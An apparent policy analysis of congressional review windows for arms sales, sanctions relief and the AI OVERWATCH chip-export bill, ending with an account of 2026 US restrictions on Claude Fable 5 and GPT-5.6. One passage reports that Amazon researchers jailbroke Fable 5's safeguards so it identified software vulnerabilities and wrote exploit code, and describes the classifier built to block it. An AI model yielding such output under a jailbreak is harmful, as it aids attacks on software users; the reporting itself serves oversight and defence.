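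In several ways this is a better window than the one for arms sales:

- It lasts 60 days if the report arrives between July 10 and September 7, so a president can't use up most of it during the summer recess.
- If both chambers pass a resolution of disapproval, the president must hold off for another 12 days, and for 10 more after a veto. A president therefore can't go ahead while Congress is preparing to override.
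- Committees in both chambers lose control of a resolution automatically after ten days.
- The House has to deal quickly with a resolution that the Senate has passed. Under the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, its committees have two days to report it, and a member can soon afterward force a vote on taking it up.

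Only the majority and minority leaders can introduce a resolution. This stops individual senators like Sanders from introducing one, but it guarantees the opposition party a chance to act.

The main test began on December 19, 2018, when the Treasury told Congress that it would lift sanctions on Rusal, a Russian aluminum producer, and two related companies. The Treasury had sanctioned the companies that April because Oleg Deripaska, a billionaire close to President Vladimir Putin, controlled them. Under the new terms, he would cut his stake in Rusal's parent company from about 70 percent to just under 45 percent. Democrats doubted that this would end his control. The notice arrived six days before Christmas and two weeks before a new Congress took office, and the law does not extend the review period in winter.

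Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, introduced a resolution of disapproval. On January 16, 2019, the Senate voted 57 to 42 to end debate on it, with 11 Republicans in favor, but the motion needed 60 votes. The House passed its own version the next day by 362 to 53, with most Republicans in favor. The House vote had no legal effect without the Senate, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions on January 27.

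Congress had removed most of the obstacles to a vote, but opponents could still filibuster the resolution itself because the law sets no limit on that debate. The law forbids debate on the motion to take up a resolution, so a minority can't filibuster that step, and it limits debate on a veto message to ten hours.

As with Iran, a resolution that overcame the filibuster could still have been vetoed. With 99 senators voting, an override would have needed 66 votes, and supporters had 57. In the House, they had far more than two-thirds. A veto might have been more awkward for Trump than for Obama, because Trump would have been defending relief for an associate of Putin against most House Republicans. It is impossible to know whether that would have led to stricter terms for Deripaska, since Trump never had to decide whether to veto.

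Congress has continued to use such windows for Russia. Trump signed a new sanctions law on September 18, 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 5334 Signed into Law* (2026). As the bill stood in July, the president could end its measures only after Russia reached and upheld a peace agreement with Ukraine, and Congress would review that decision, according to FDD Action's *Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act of 2026* (2026). The 2017 window covers only the sanctions that the law lists. In June 2026 Keating, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding sanctions imposed under a 2021 executive order, which is the basis for much of the American response to the invasion of Ukraine.

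### The Iran memorandum, 2026

The Iran act has no expiry date, and in June 2026 it applied, or should have applied, to a second agreement. The Trump administration signed a memorandum of understanding with Iran that promised immediate waivers for Iranian oil exports, and sent it to Congress on June 18. On June 22, day 4 of the 30-day review, the Treasury issued a license pausing the oil sanctions.

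Duncan Hollis and Orde Kittrie, law professors who disagree about Iran policy, argued in *Why Hasn't the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that this appeared to break the law. The act covers any agreement "related to the nuclear program of Iran", whether or not it is legally binding. In the memorandum, Iran promised not to develop nuclear weapons and to keep its program unchanged during further talks. Hollis and Kittrie also found no sign that Congress had received the side letters, the verification report or the presidential certification that the law requires.

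The administration relied on an unpublished Justice Department opinion. The administration could have argued that the memorandum was only a promise to negotiate, with no verifiable nuclear commitments. The Congressional Research Service thought such an argument possible but added that Congress may have meant to cover such agreements.

The critics' reading seems better, and some people who wanted the diplomacy to succeed shared it. An article in Just Security called the act a threat to the talks because it would delay the promised relief for about 35 days. Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School made the legal case against the waivers in Executive Functions' *The President is Legally Barred from Waiving Iranian Sanctions*. But he told Semafor that a lawsuit would probably fail because few people would have the legal right, or standing, to bring one.

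The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which opposed the deal, estimated in *Treasury License for Iranian Petroleum Is Unwise* (2026) that the early relief freed 67 million barrels of stranded oil worth $8 billion to $9 billion and allowed further exports worth up to $135 million a day. Iran may not have sold all of that oil. The memorandum collapsed on July 7, after American strikes on Iran and Iranian attacks on shipping, according to Legis1. The 30 days would have ended on July 18, so if the administration had waited, the agreement would have failed before Iran received any of this relief, and Congress would not have needed to vote.

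### Whose decision, who can block a vote, and what Congress can undo

The table compares the procedures in the four laws.

| | Arms sales | Regulations | Iran agreements | Russia sanctions relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to object | 15 or 30 calendar days | 60 Senate session days | 30 calendar days (60 in summer 2015) | 30 calendar days (60 in summer) |
| Getting out of a Senate committee | Majority vote | 30 signatures | Ordinary rules | Automatic after 10 days |
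| Votes needed to end Senate debate | None, because of a time limit | None, because of a time limit | 60 | 60 |
| Special House procedure | Only if the committee reports | None | None | Automatic discharge |
| Decisions cancelled | 0 | 43 | 0 | 0 |

Neither more time nor better House procedures explain the results. Opponents of the Iran deal had 60 days and failed, and the Russia law has the best House procedure of the four. The Congressional Review Act has no special House procedure, but it has worked whenever the House majority wanted to use it.

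Whether Congress can block a decision depends mostly on whether the president now in office made it. Presidents signed resolutions against rules from their predecessors' appointees and vetoed those against rules from their own. Arms sales, the Iran deal and the relief for Rusal all came from the sitting president, so opponents needed two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Copying the carry-over rule into those laws would add little, because a new president can usually stop an undelivered weapon or restore a sanction without Congress. Carry-over is valuable for regulations because repealing them without Congress is slow.

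The filibuster matters most when the president is willing to sign a resolution of disapproval. Republicans held 53 Senate seats in 2025, and a 60-vote requirement would probably have saved many of the 22 rules they cancelled that year. When the president is sure to veto, a time limit on debate can't block the decision by itself, as the arms sale vetoes of 2019 show. But it does let the majority hold a final vote and force the president to respond in public, which opponents of the Iran deal and the Rusal decision were never able to do.

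The remaining condition is that Congress can still undo the decision when it votes. It could cancel a 2013 bulletin in 2018 and a 2022 land plan in 2025 because both were legal instructions it could declare void. Even then, some effects are hard to reverse, such as what companies have already spent to comply. Sanctions relief is harder to undo because the Treasury can restore a sanction but can't recover oil revenue that a government has already spent, and a weapons delivery is even harder to undo.

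Congress depends more on a waiting period when it can undo less afterward. It hardly needs one for most regulations, which it can undo later. For Iran's oil, the wait was the only part of the law that could have made a difference. The administration ended it after four days, and neither a court nor Congress stopped it.

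## The AI OVERWATCH Act and chip exports

The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before licensing exports of advanced AI chips to China and a few other countries. Its sponsors borrowed the review window from arms sales. They wanted Congress to have a say before the chips were shipped because chips, like missiles, are hard to get back once delivered. The bill would ban exports of the most powerful chips rather than rely on review. By December 4, 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to add the bill to the annual defense bill but had not released the final text.

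### The decision to sell the H200

AI developers train and run their models on specialized processors, many of them designed by the American company Nvidia. For years Republicans and Democrats both supported keeping the best ones from China, which can't make enough advanced chips for its own AI industry. The second Trump administration was less consistent. In April 2025 it announced a ban on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall just below the export limits, then reversed the ban a few months later. In December 2025 it said it would allow sales to China of the far more powerful H200 and of the MI325X, made by Nvidia's rival AMD, with a 25 percent tariff on both.

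In a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses for these chips and began judging each application on its merits. Exporters had to attest that their Chinese customers screened users to keep the chips from the military. The rule also capped shipments of each chip at half its US sales. Khawam calculates that China could still buy nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, roughly twice its own expected output of such chips in 2026.

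Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the conditions. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, doubted that anyone could verify compliance, because a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside China.

### From a House bill to the defense bill

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced H.R. 6875 on December 18, 2025. In the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025), he said Congress should oversee chip sales to adversaries just as it oversees arms sales. The committee approved an amended version of the bill on January 21, 2026, by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. Republicans cast both votes against it, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*. The amended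 version added a ban, negotiated by the two parties, on sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200.

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Senate version, S. 4456, on April 30, with two more sponsors from each party.

Sponsors in both chambers then turned to the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A president who would veto a separate chip bill may hesitate to veto that one. The same approach had failed in 2025. The Senate passed Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, but negotiators dropped it from the final defense bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

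In June 2026, Mast drafted an amendment to add his bill to the House defense bill. In July, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) announced that the Senate's defense bill would include the AI OVERWATCH Act. The Senate bill then stalled when its supporters withdrew, on July 23, the motion to take it up, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service. By mid-October, the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

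The chip measures gained support late in the year. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) connects the renewed interest to a national security scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and suggests that the president may have had to bargain. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled his support on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

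*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. The package also includes the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track chips they ship abroad, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

### Which chips get a review and which get a ban

The bill sorts chips mainly by total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Performance density is that figure divided by the chip's area. The thresholds below come from S. 4456, the U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), and apply only to chips intended for data centers.

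| | Covered chips: notice and review | Restricted chips: ban |
|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 4,800 or more | 21,000 or more |
| Lower performance with high density | 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2 | 1,600 with a density of 21 |
| Speed of moving data | 1,400 gigabytes a second to memory, 1,100 to other chips, or 1,700 combined | No separate test |
| Chips first marketed after January 1, 2026 | Same tests | Any chip that meets a covered test for performance or density |
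| Examples | Nvidia H200, AMD MI325X | Nvidia Blackwell |

The rule for newer chips should stop Nvidia from repeating what it did with the H20. A new chip as powerful as the H200 would fall under the ban, although the H200 itself gets only a review. However, the rule leaves out the test for data speed, so a new chip with modest processing power and very fast memory, much like the H20, would probably still qualify for review.

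The license requirement covers buyers in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia, and companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those countries. The secretary of state can add others from an existing list of countries under arms restrictions. Unlike the arms sales law, the bill sets no minimum value for notifying Congress, and it forbids general licenses that would cover many exports at once. The Commerce Department therefore could not avoid review by approving small lots, as the State Department did with bomb components for Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

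For each license, the department would send the application and the proposed license to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. It would also have to certify that:

- the buyer has not helped, does not help and will not help an adversary's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber operations, even indirectly;
- the sale will not reduce the supply of chips for American buyers;
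- it will not harm the American lead in installed computing power over the buyer's country;
- it will not harm national security.

If read literally, these conditions could stop more sales than the review itself. Any large shipment of H200s adds to China's computing power, so an official would struggle to certify that it does not reduce the American lead. But the executive branch itself judges whether the conditions are met. In 1986, President Reagan readily certified that Saudi Arabia had helped toward peace, although many in Congress doubted it.

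The conditions also seem to have become easier to meet. Banks's July summary of the defense bill version lists certifications about American supply, manufacturing capacity, existing rules on buyers and uses, and unauthorized remote access. It doesn't mention the lead in computing power or a general finding on national security.

### What each version lets Congress do

Mast's original bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), followed section 36 closely. Congress could stop the Commerce Department from issuing a license by enacting a joint resolution against the license within 30 days. The Senate would use the same fast procedure as for arms sales, so a single senator could force a vote. The bill also kept section 36's weakness in the House, where a resolution would get priority only after the committee reported it.

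S. 4456 keeps the notice and the wait but does not provide for a joint resolution or a fast procedure. Congress could still pass an ordinary law blocking a license during the 30 days, but supporters would have to get it through the Banking Committee and find 60 senators to end debate. The Iran nuclear deal survived under similar rules in 2015 because only 58 senators voted to end debate on a resolution disapproving it.

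Summaries from FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports both bills, reflect this difference. For the House bill, FDD Action (2026) says that Congress could block a license by enacting a joint resolution. *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (FDD Action, 2026) describes certifications and notice but no power for Congress to block a license.

| | H.R. 6875 as introduced | S. 4456 | Agreed defense bill, as reported |
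|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 for notices from July 10 to September 7 | 30 days |
| Joint resolution | Yes | Not mentioned | Congress can block a license, by a method not yet public |
| Fast procedure | Senate; House only after the committee reports | None | Text not released |
| Emergency waiver | None | None | Text not released |
| Ban on the most powerful chips | None | Yes, with no end date | At least 18 months |

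Faisal reports that the agreed version would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for chips below the ban. Banks's July summary doesn't mention this power. Negotiators may have adopted the House provision, or Faisal may be loosely describing a notice period. If the final text lacks the fast procedure, a Senate majority leader who supports a sale could decline to schedule a vote.

In January, Mast's committee added the longer summer period, which was not in his first draft. Its dates in S. 4456 match those in the 2017 law on Russia sanctions. Neither bill extends the period in winter, the season when the Treasury notified Congress of its plan to lift sanctions on Rusal.

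The AI OVERWATCH Act has no emergency waiver, which is the easiest way around the review window for arms sales. Secretary of State Marco Rubio used the arms sales waiver repeatedly in spring 2026. Khawam, discussing the most advanced chips, finds the omission defensible because nobody can plausibly need to send them to China, Russia or Iran in an emergency. The same seems true of the H200.

If a president's officials had approved a license, the president would presumably veto a resolution against it, so opponents would still need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. They might come closer than opponents of arms sales usually do, because a vote against chips for China does not offend an ally. The nearest precedent is the 2019 decision on Rusal, when opponents had a veto-proof majority in the House but not in the Senate.

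Another provision in both bills may give Congress more leverage than the review. It cancels every existing license to export covered chips to these countries and makes the Commerce Department refuse new ones until 14 days after it sends Congress a strategy for competing with China in AI. Neither bill sets a deadline for the strategy, but an administration that delays it can't approve any of these exports in the meantime. During the review, delay by Congress helps the administration, because a sale goes ahead when the time runs out. Banks's July summary still includes the strategy but does not mention the freeze on licenses.

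### Why the sponsors banned Blackwell sales

If Congress does nothing, a review window lets a sale go ahead, while a ban blocks it. Congress can stop an H200 sale under review only by overriding a veto, which 34 senators can prevent. A Blackwell sale stays illegal until the ban expires or Congress changes the law. A president who wanted to lift the ban early would need majorities in both chambers and, in practice, 60 senators to end debate.

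Members of Congress who wanted to be sure of keeping Blackwell chips out of China had good reason not to rely on review. They had to get the ban enacted only once, and they could do it in a bill the president had other reasons to sign. To stop individual licenses, they would have to assemble a coalition each time, usually against the president.

A less flattering explanation for the two tiers is that the sponsors banned the chips Trump did not want to sell and wrote a weaker check for those he did. Trump was already refusing to allow Blackwell sales, and Bloomberg Law's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) describes the ban as putting existing controls into law. Banks presented it as affirming the president's policy. Both explanations are probably right. The rule for newer chips suggests that the sponsors also wanted to limit Trump's future choices, since it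 covers products as powerful as ones he had just approved.

Congress has legislated this way before. The Arms Export Control Act prohibits arms exports to state sponsors of terrorism, though the president can waive the ban. In the defense bill for 1999, Congress moved commercial satellites to the stricter rules for weapons because it worried about technology reaching China.

Khawam would have preferred review for both tiers. A ban reflects one judgment of the threat, and it can long outlast the reasons for it because statutes are hard to change. A review process adapts as circumstances change, which he thinks is partly why the arms sales law has lasted 50 years. Review also lets the executive quietly withdraw a proposal that Congress dislikes. Khawam's version would include informal holds and no emergency waiver. He accepts that it would work only if the executive treated congressional oversight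 as legitimate, and says the drafters probably concluded they couldn't count on that.

Some critics of the H200 decision would go further than the bill. Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that no export policy can be both permissive and enforceable, and that the United States should not sell China any AI chips.

The agreed version partly addresses Khawam's worry about outdated bans by adding an expiry date. The text that Mast's committee approved had fixed the thresholds until at least two years after the administration submitted its strategy, which is probably why news reports called it a two-year ban. According to Khawam, that would have covered most of Trump's second term. If Trump signs the 18-month version at the end of December 2026, the minimum period will end around the end of June 2028, more than six months before he leaves office.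 Blackwell chips will be further behind the newest ones by then, so the expiry may matter less for them than for their successors.

### Presidential authority, delay and lost markets

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI when Mast's committee voted, shared a social media post calling the bill an assault on presidential authority, with the comment "Correct." About a dozen conservative influencers made the same complaint in strikingly similar posts within two days, and two of the posts contained the same typing error. Mast blamed Nvidia, but nobody has shown who, if anyone, paid for the posts.

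This is a weak legal objection. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and the president controls exports under laws that Congress passed. A joint resolution also goes to the president, so it avoids the defect the Supreme Court found in *Chadha*. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, said the bill carried out Trump's own plan for American companies to lead in AI.

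The better objection is the practical one that Trump, who has used chip licenses in trade negotiations with China, would have less to offer at short notice if every license required a month's wait and had to meet strict conditions. The sponsors would reply that security controls should never have been part of those negotiations.

Nvidia and AMD would also face delay and uncertainty on each license. But the bill imposes the wait only on sales to adversaries, and Chinese buyers of the H200 already have to wait for their own government's permission. For other markets, the bill would speed up exports by exempting approved American cloud companies from some license requirements if they keep control of the chips. According to Axios, Mast's general argument for review was that in an AI arms race, members of Congress should want to know what chipmakers hope to sell to adversaries.

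The disagreement over lost markets is harder to settle. Sacks argues that strict controls give Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a protected market, while sales keep Chinese AI companies dependent on American hardware. In reply, FDD Action cites McGuire's estimate that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. By the same account, three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce until 2028 or 2029. Three million is more than was likely, since it is over three times the number Khawam thinks the January rule would have allowed. Even so, the permitted number would have added very substantially to China's supply.

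China's behavior doesn't fit Sacks's theory well either. Its government told companies not to buy H20s and to pause their H200 orders, and later reportedly made them buy domestic chips alongside imported ones. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association said in January that China imports chips "to catch up better". If Beijing is determined to build its own chip industry, American sales would do little to prevent it. But Beijing's restrictions would also limit how many American chips reach China, which makes the sales less dangerous than their critics fear.

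The bill would require the government to assess, as part of a strategy, whether China would reduce its own chip production if it could buy American chips. Mast's original bill gave that assessment to the Director of National Intelligence, but S. 4456 gives it to the commerce secretary and other officials, with the director only coordinating. The Commerce Department, which issues the export licenses, would therefore lead the study of whether they work.

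In July, Beijing also objected to the measures, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Nvidia had dropped its opposition by December. When Huang testified to the Banking Committee on December 3, Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the earlier bill and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?" The company had less to lose by then. It had stopped selling H200s under license and told investors to expect no revenue from China, although sales of less advanced chips there had brought in $2.4 billion in the latest quarter. Congress was already angry about chip smuggling, which Huang acknowledged at the hearing, so further opposition might have hurt Nvidia more than the bill would.

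### Building informal review at the Commerce Department

A 30-day window is too short for Congress to evaluate a complicated sale, and blocking one takes too many votes. Khawam therefore regards the formal window for arms sales as a backstop. Most of the useful oversight happens earlier, in tiered review, when committee leaders can ask questions in confidence and place informal holds. The AI OVERWATCH Act copies the formal window but doesn't create that earlier stage, and Khawam doubts that a law could. Without it, he warns, Congress would have to either allow sales it hadn't properly examined or block them on incomplete information.

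The Commerce Department could start such a practice without a new law by promising it in a letter, as a general did in 1976 when the Defense Department began previewing arms sales. Commerce would need to show the committees an application before deciding on it, as the State Department does for commercial arms sales, because the bill requires notice only after there is a proposed license.

The committees would need staff with security clearances who could judge whether a Chinese cloud company was likely to share its chips with the army. House Foreign Affairs has long dealt with such questions in arms sales, while the Senate Banking Committee spends much of its time on financial regulation. But the Banking Committee considers the president's nominees to run export controls, so its leaders could ask a nominee to promise to give early notice and respect holds.

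It would be harder to give the administration and Congress a reason to cooperate on chip exports than on arms sales. Confidential review of arms sales spares an ally public embarrassment, which the administration and most members of Congress usually want to avoid. Few members would mind embarrassing a Chinese buyer, and many would gain politically from opposing the sale in public. The administration would also be sharing its plans with committees that had written the law to restrain it. It might still prefer to learn of an objection early, so it could drop a license before promising it to Beijing.

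Relations between Congress and the Commerce Department were poor at the end of 2026. Paktechstan, the site that published Faisal's article, also reported that the Senate had voted to subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he failed to appear at a December 17 hearing on Nvidia chips in China. Nvidia is not selling licensed H200s, so the department may have few license applications through which to establish a new practice.

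## The releases of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted two frontier models within two weeks. On June 12 it ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to Claude Fable 5, which the company had released to the public three days earlier. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. Executive officials made both decisions with no formal involvement from Congress. The first restriction lasted 19 days and the second about 12, so a 30-day review window starting with either decision would have outlasted the restriction.

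### Executive Order 14409

The government's main worry was hacking. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company shared it only with selected partners. Support for checking such models before release grew that spring. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting them "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security.

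An early draft of an executive order gave the government 90 days to review a model, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). President Trump pulled the draft in May, hours before the signing ceremony, because he worried that it would slow American companies. David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, reportedly helped persuade him to pull it, and dropped his opposition once the review period fell to 30 days.

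Trump signed the shorter version on June 2. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, and to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable ones. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can:

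- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The government's 30 days come before the release to selected partners, although press accounts often describe them as a wait before public release. If a developer stages its release, the public may get the model weeks after the 30 days end.

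Section 3 of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in that section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. So the order created no power to license models, but it didn't stop an agency from trying to use an existing one. Ten days later the Commerce Department tried this, although the order had given it only a consulting role in testing models.

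The order doesn't mention Congress and requires no report to it.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The dates for the letter's publication and the lawsuit come from an essay on the legal issues, the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

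| Day | Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| – | June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| 0 | June 12 | The Commerce Department sends its order, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 4 | June 16 | Bloomberg publishes the order |
| 11 | June 23 | A legal technology company sues the government |
| 14 | June 26 | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations |
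| 18 | June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 19 | July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred every foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Export rules define a foreign national as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, so the order also applied to some of Anthropic's employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from Americans too.

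Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials knew this would happen and had wanted to block the model for everyone. Axios reported an unnamed official's account that supports this reading. The official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and wanted the model locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its defenses.

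The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the finding to the government, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

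Sacks publicly defended the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes his account, in which the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the government used export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had found only minor, already known vulnerabilities. When it later gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. A security researcher quoted by the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, had reviewed the findings and said the Amazon team was simply "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

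Anthropic's case looks stronger on this point. Its comparison is specific, and outsiders could repeat it with models already on the market. Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence when issuing the order. But Anthropic had a large commercial interest in the answer, and its test doesn't rule out that someone could have extended the jailbreak to get more out of Fable 5 than Amazon did.

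To end the restriction, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department had lifted the controls after coordinating with the company and others in government, GovConWire reported.

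Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. These promises may matter more than the classifier, because an attacker whom the classifier stopped could switch to another model if other models could do the same things. The promises resemble President Reagan's 1981 commitments to senators about the AWACS aircraft, but Anthropic made its promises to the executive branch, and Congress had no part in setting them.

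The unnamed official's explanation also fits the timing. Executive Order 14409 gave agencies until July 2 to start strengthening government systems, and the controls ended on June 30. This may be a coincidence, since neither side gave the deadline as the reason for ending the controls.

### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export and takes effect without public rulemaking. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. But an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. It was also the first time the government had used export controls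 to restrict access to an AI model, Rozenshtein notes.

The letter's legal basis was weak in places. It cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to all foreigners and identified no such use. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither provision settles whether a company exports a model by letting a foreigner use it.

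Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who sends Fable 5 a prompt gets back only an answer and never sees the weights, which stay on the servers. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service that the rules don't cover.

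The government could make two arguments in reply. The first relies on distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers that people can, with effort, reverse engineer source code from a compiled program, yet the rules don't treat sharing the compiled program with a foreigner as an export. The second argument is that a model's answers can themselves be controlled technology if they contain what someone needs to build a cyberweapon. This argument is more promising, but the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not name any dangerous kind of answer.

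The House had already passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law didn't clearly cover such use, though he calls the government's authority plausible. Doubts about that authority seem strong for ordinary users and much weaker for foreign employees who handle the weights directly.

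Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, arguing that using a model over the internet is not an export. The controls ended a week later, so a court had very little time to rule. Anthropic had disputed the order but obeyed it the same evening. Such an order can therefore take full effect and achieve most of its purpose before a judge or legislature considers whether it is lawful.

### Twelve days of limited access to GPT-5.6

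OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its release. The company knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, made the request to limit GPT-5.6's release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. A source said GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, but OpenAI thought the model was better at helping people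 find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks.

Altman told staff in a June 25 memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. OpenAI's public announcement the next day, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, was milder, describing the first users as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI treated its arrangement as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. OpenAI said it had agreed because this seemed the best path to a broad release within weeks, but that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

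CAISI did the additional testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer CAISI's questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had cleared the model for broad release. Axios published the story, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), on July 8, and OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9.

That day Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*), but he did not say what they were. Anthropic published a long account of what it had changed and promised, so outsiders can judge whether its changes were worth the delay, which they can't do for GPT-5.6.

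### The day counts

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Commerce Department | Two White House offices, then the Commerce Department |
| Means | Order under export law | Request |
| When | Three days after public release | Before public release |
| Restriction began | June 12 | June 26 |
| Restriction lifted | June 30 (day 18) | Reported July 8 (day 12) |
| Public access | July 1 (day 19) | July 9 (day 13) |
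| Day 30 | July 12 | July 26 |

Both restrictions ended with at least 11 days left in a 30-day review window. Members of Congress who used the full window to study either decision would have finished after the executive had reversed it.

The counts depend on the starting point. The process for GPT-5.6 took about six weeks if counted from when officials first saw the model. Government testers had also spent part of the weeks before June 9 attacking Fable 5's safeguards, so they were familiar with the model before the order.

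The Commerce Department could stop Fable 5 after its release because users reached it through servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. It could not have done so if Anthropic had released the model's weights openly.

### The unpublished framework

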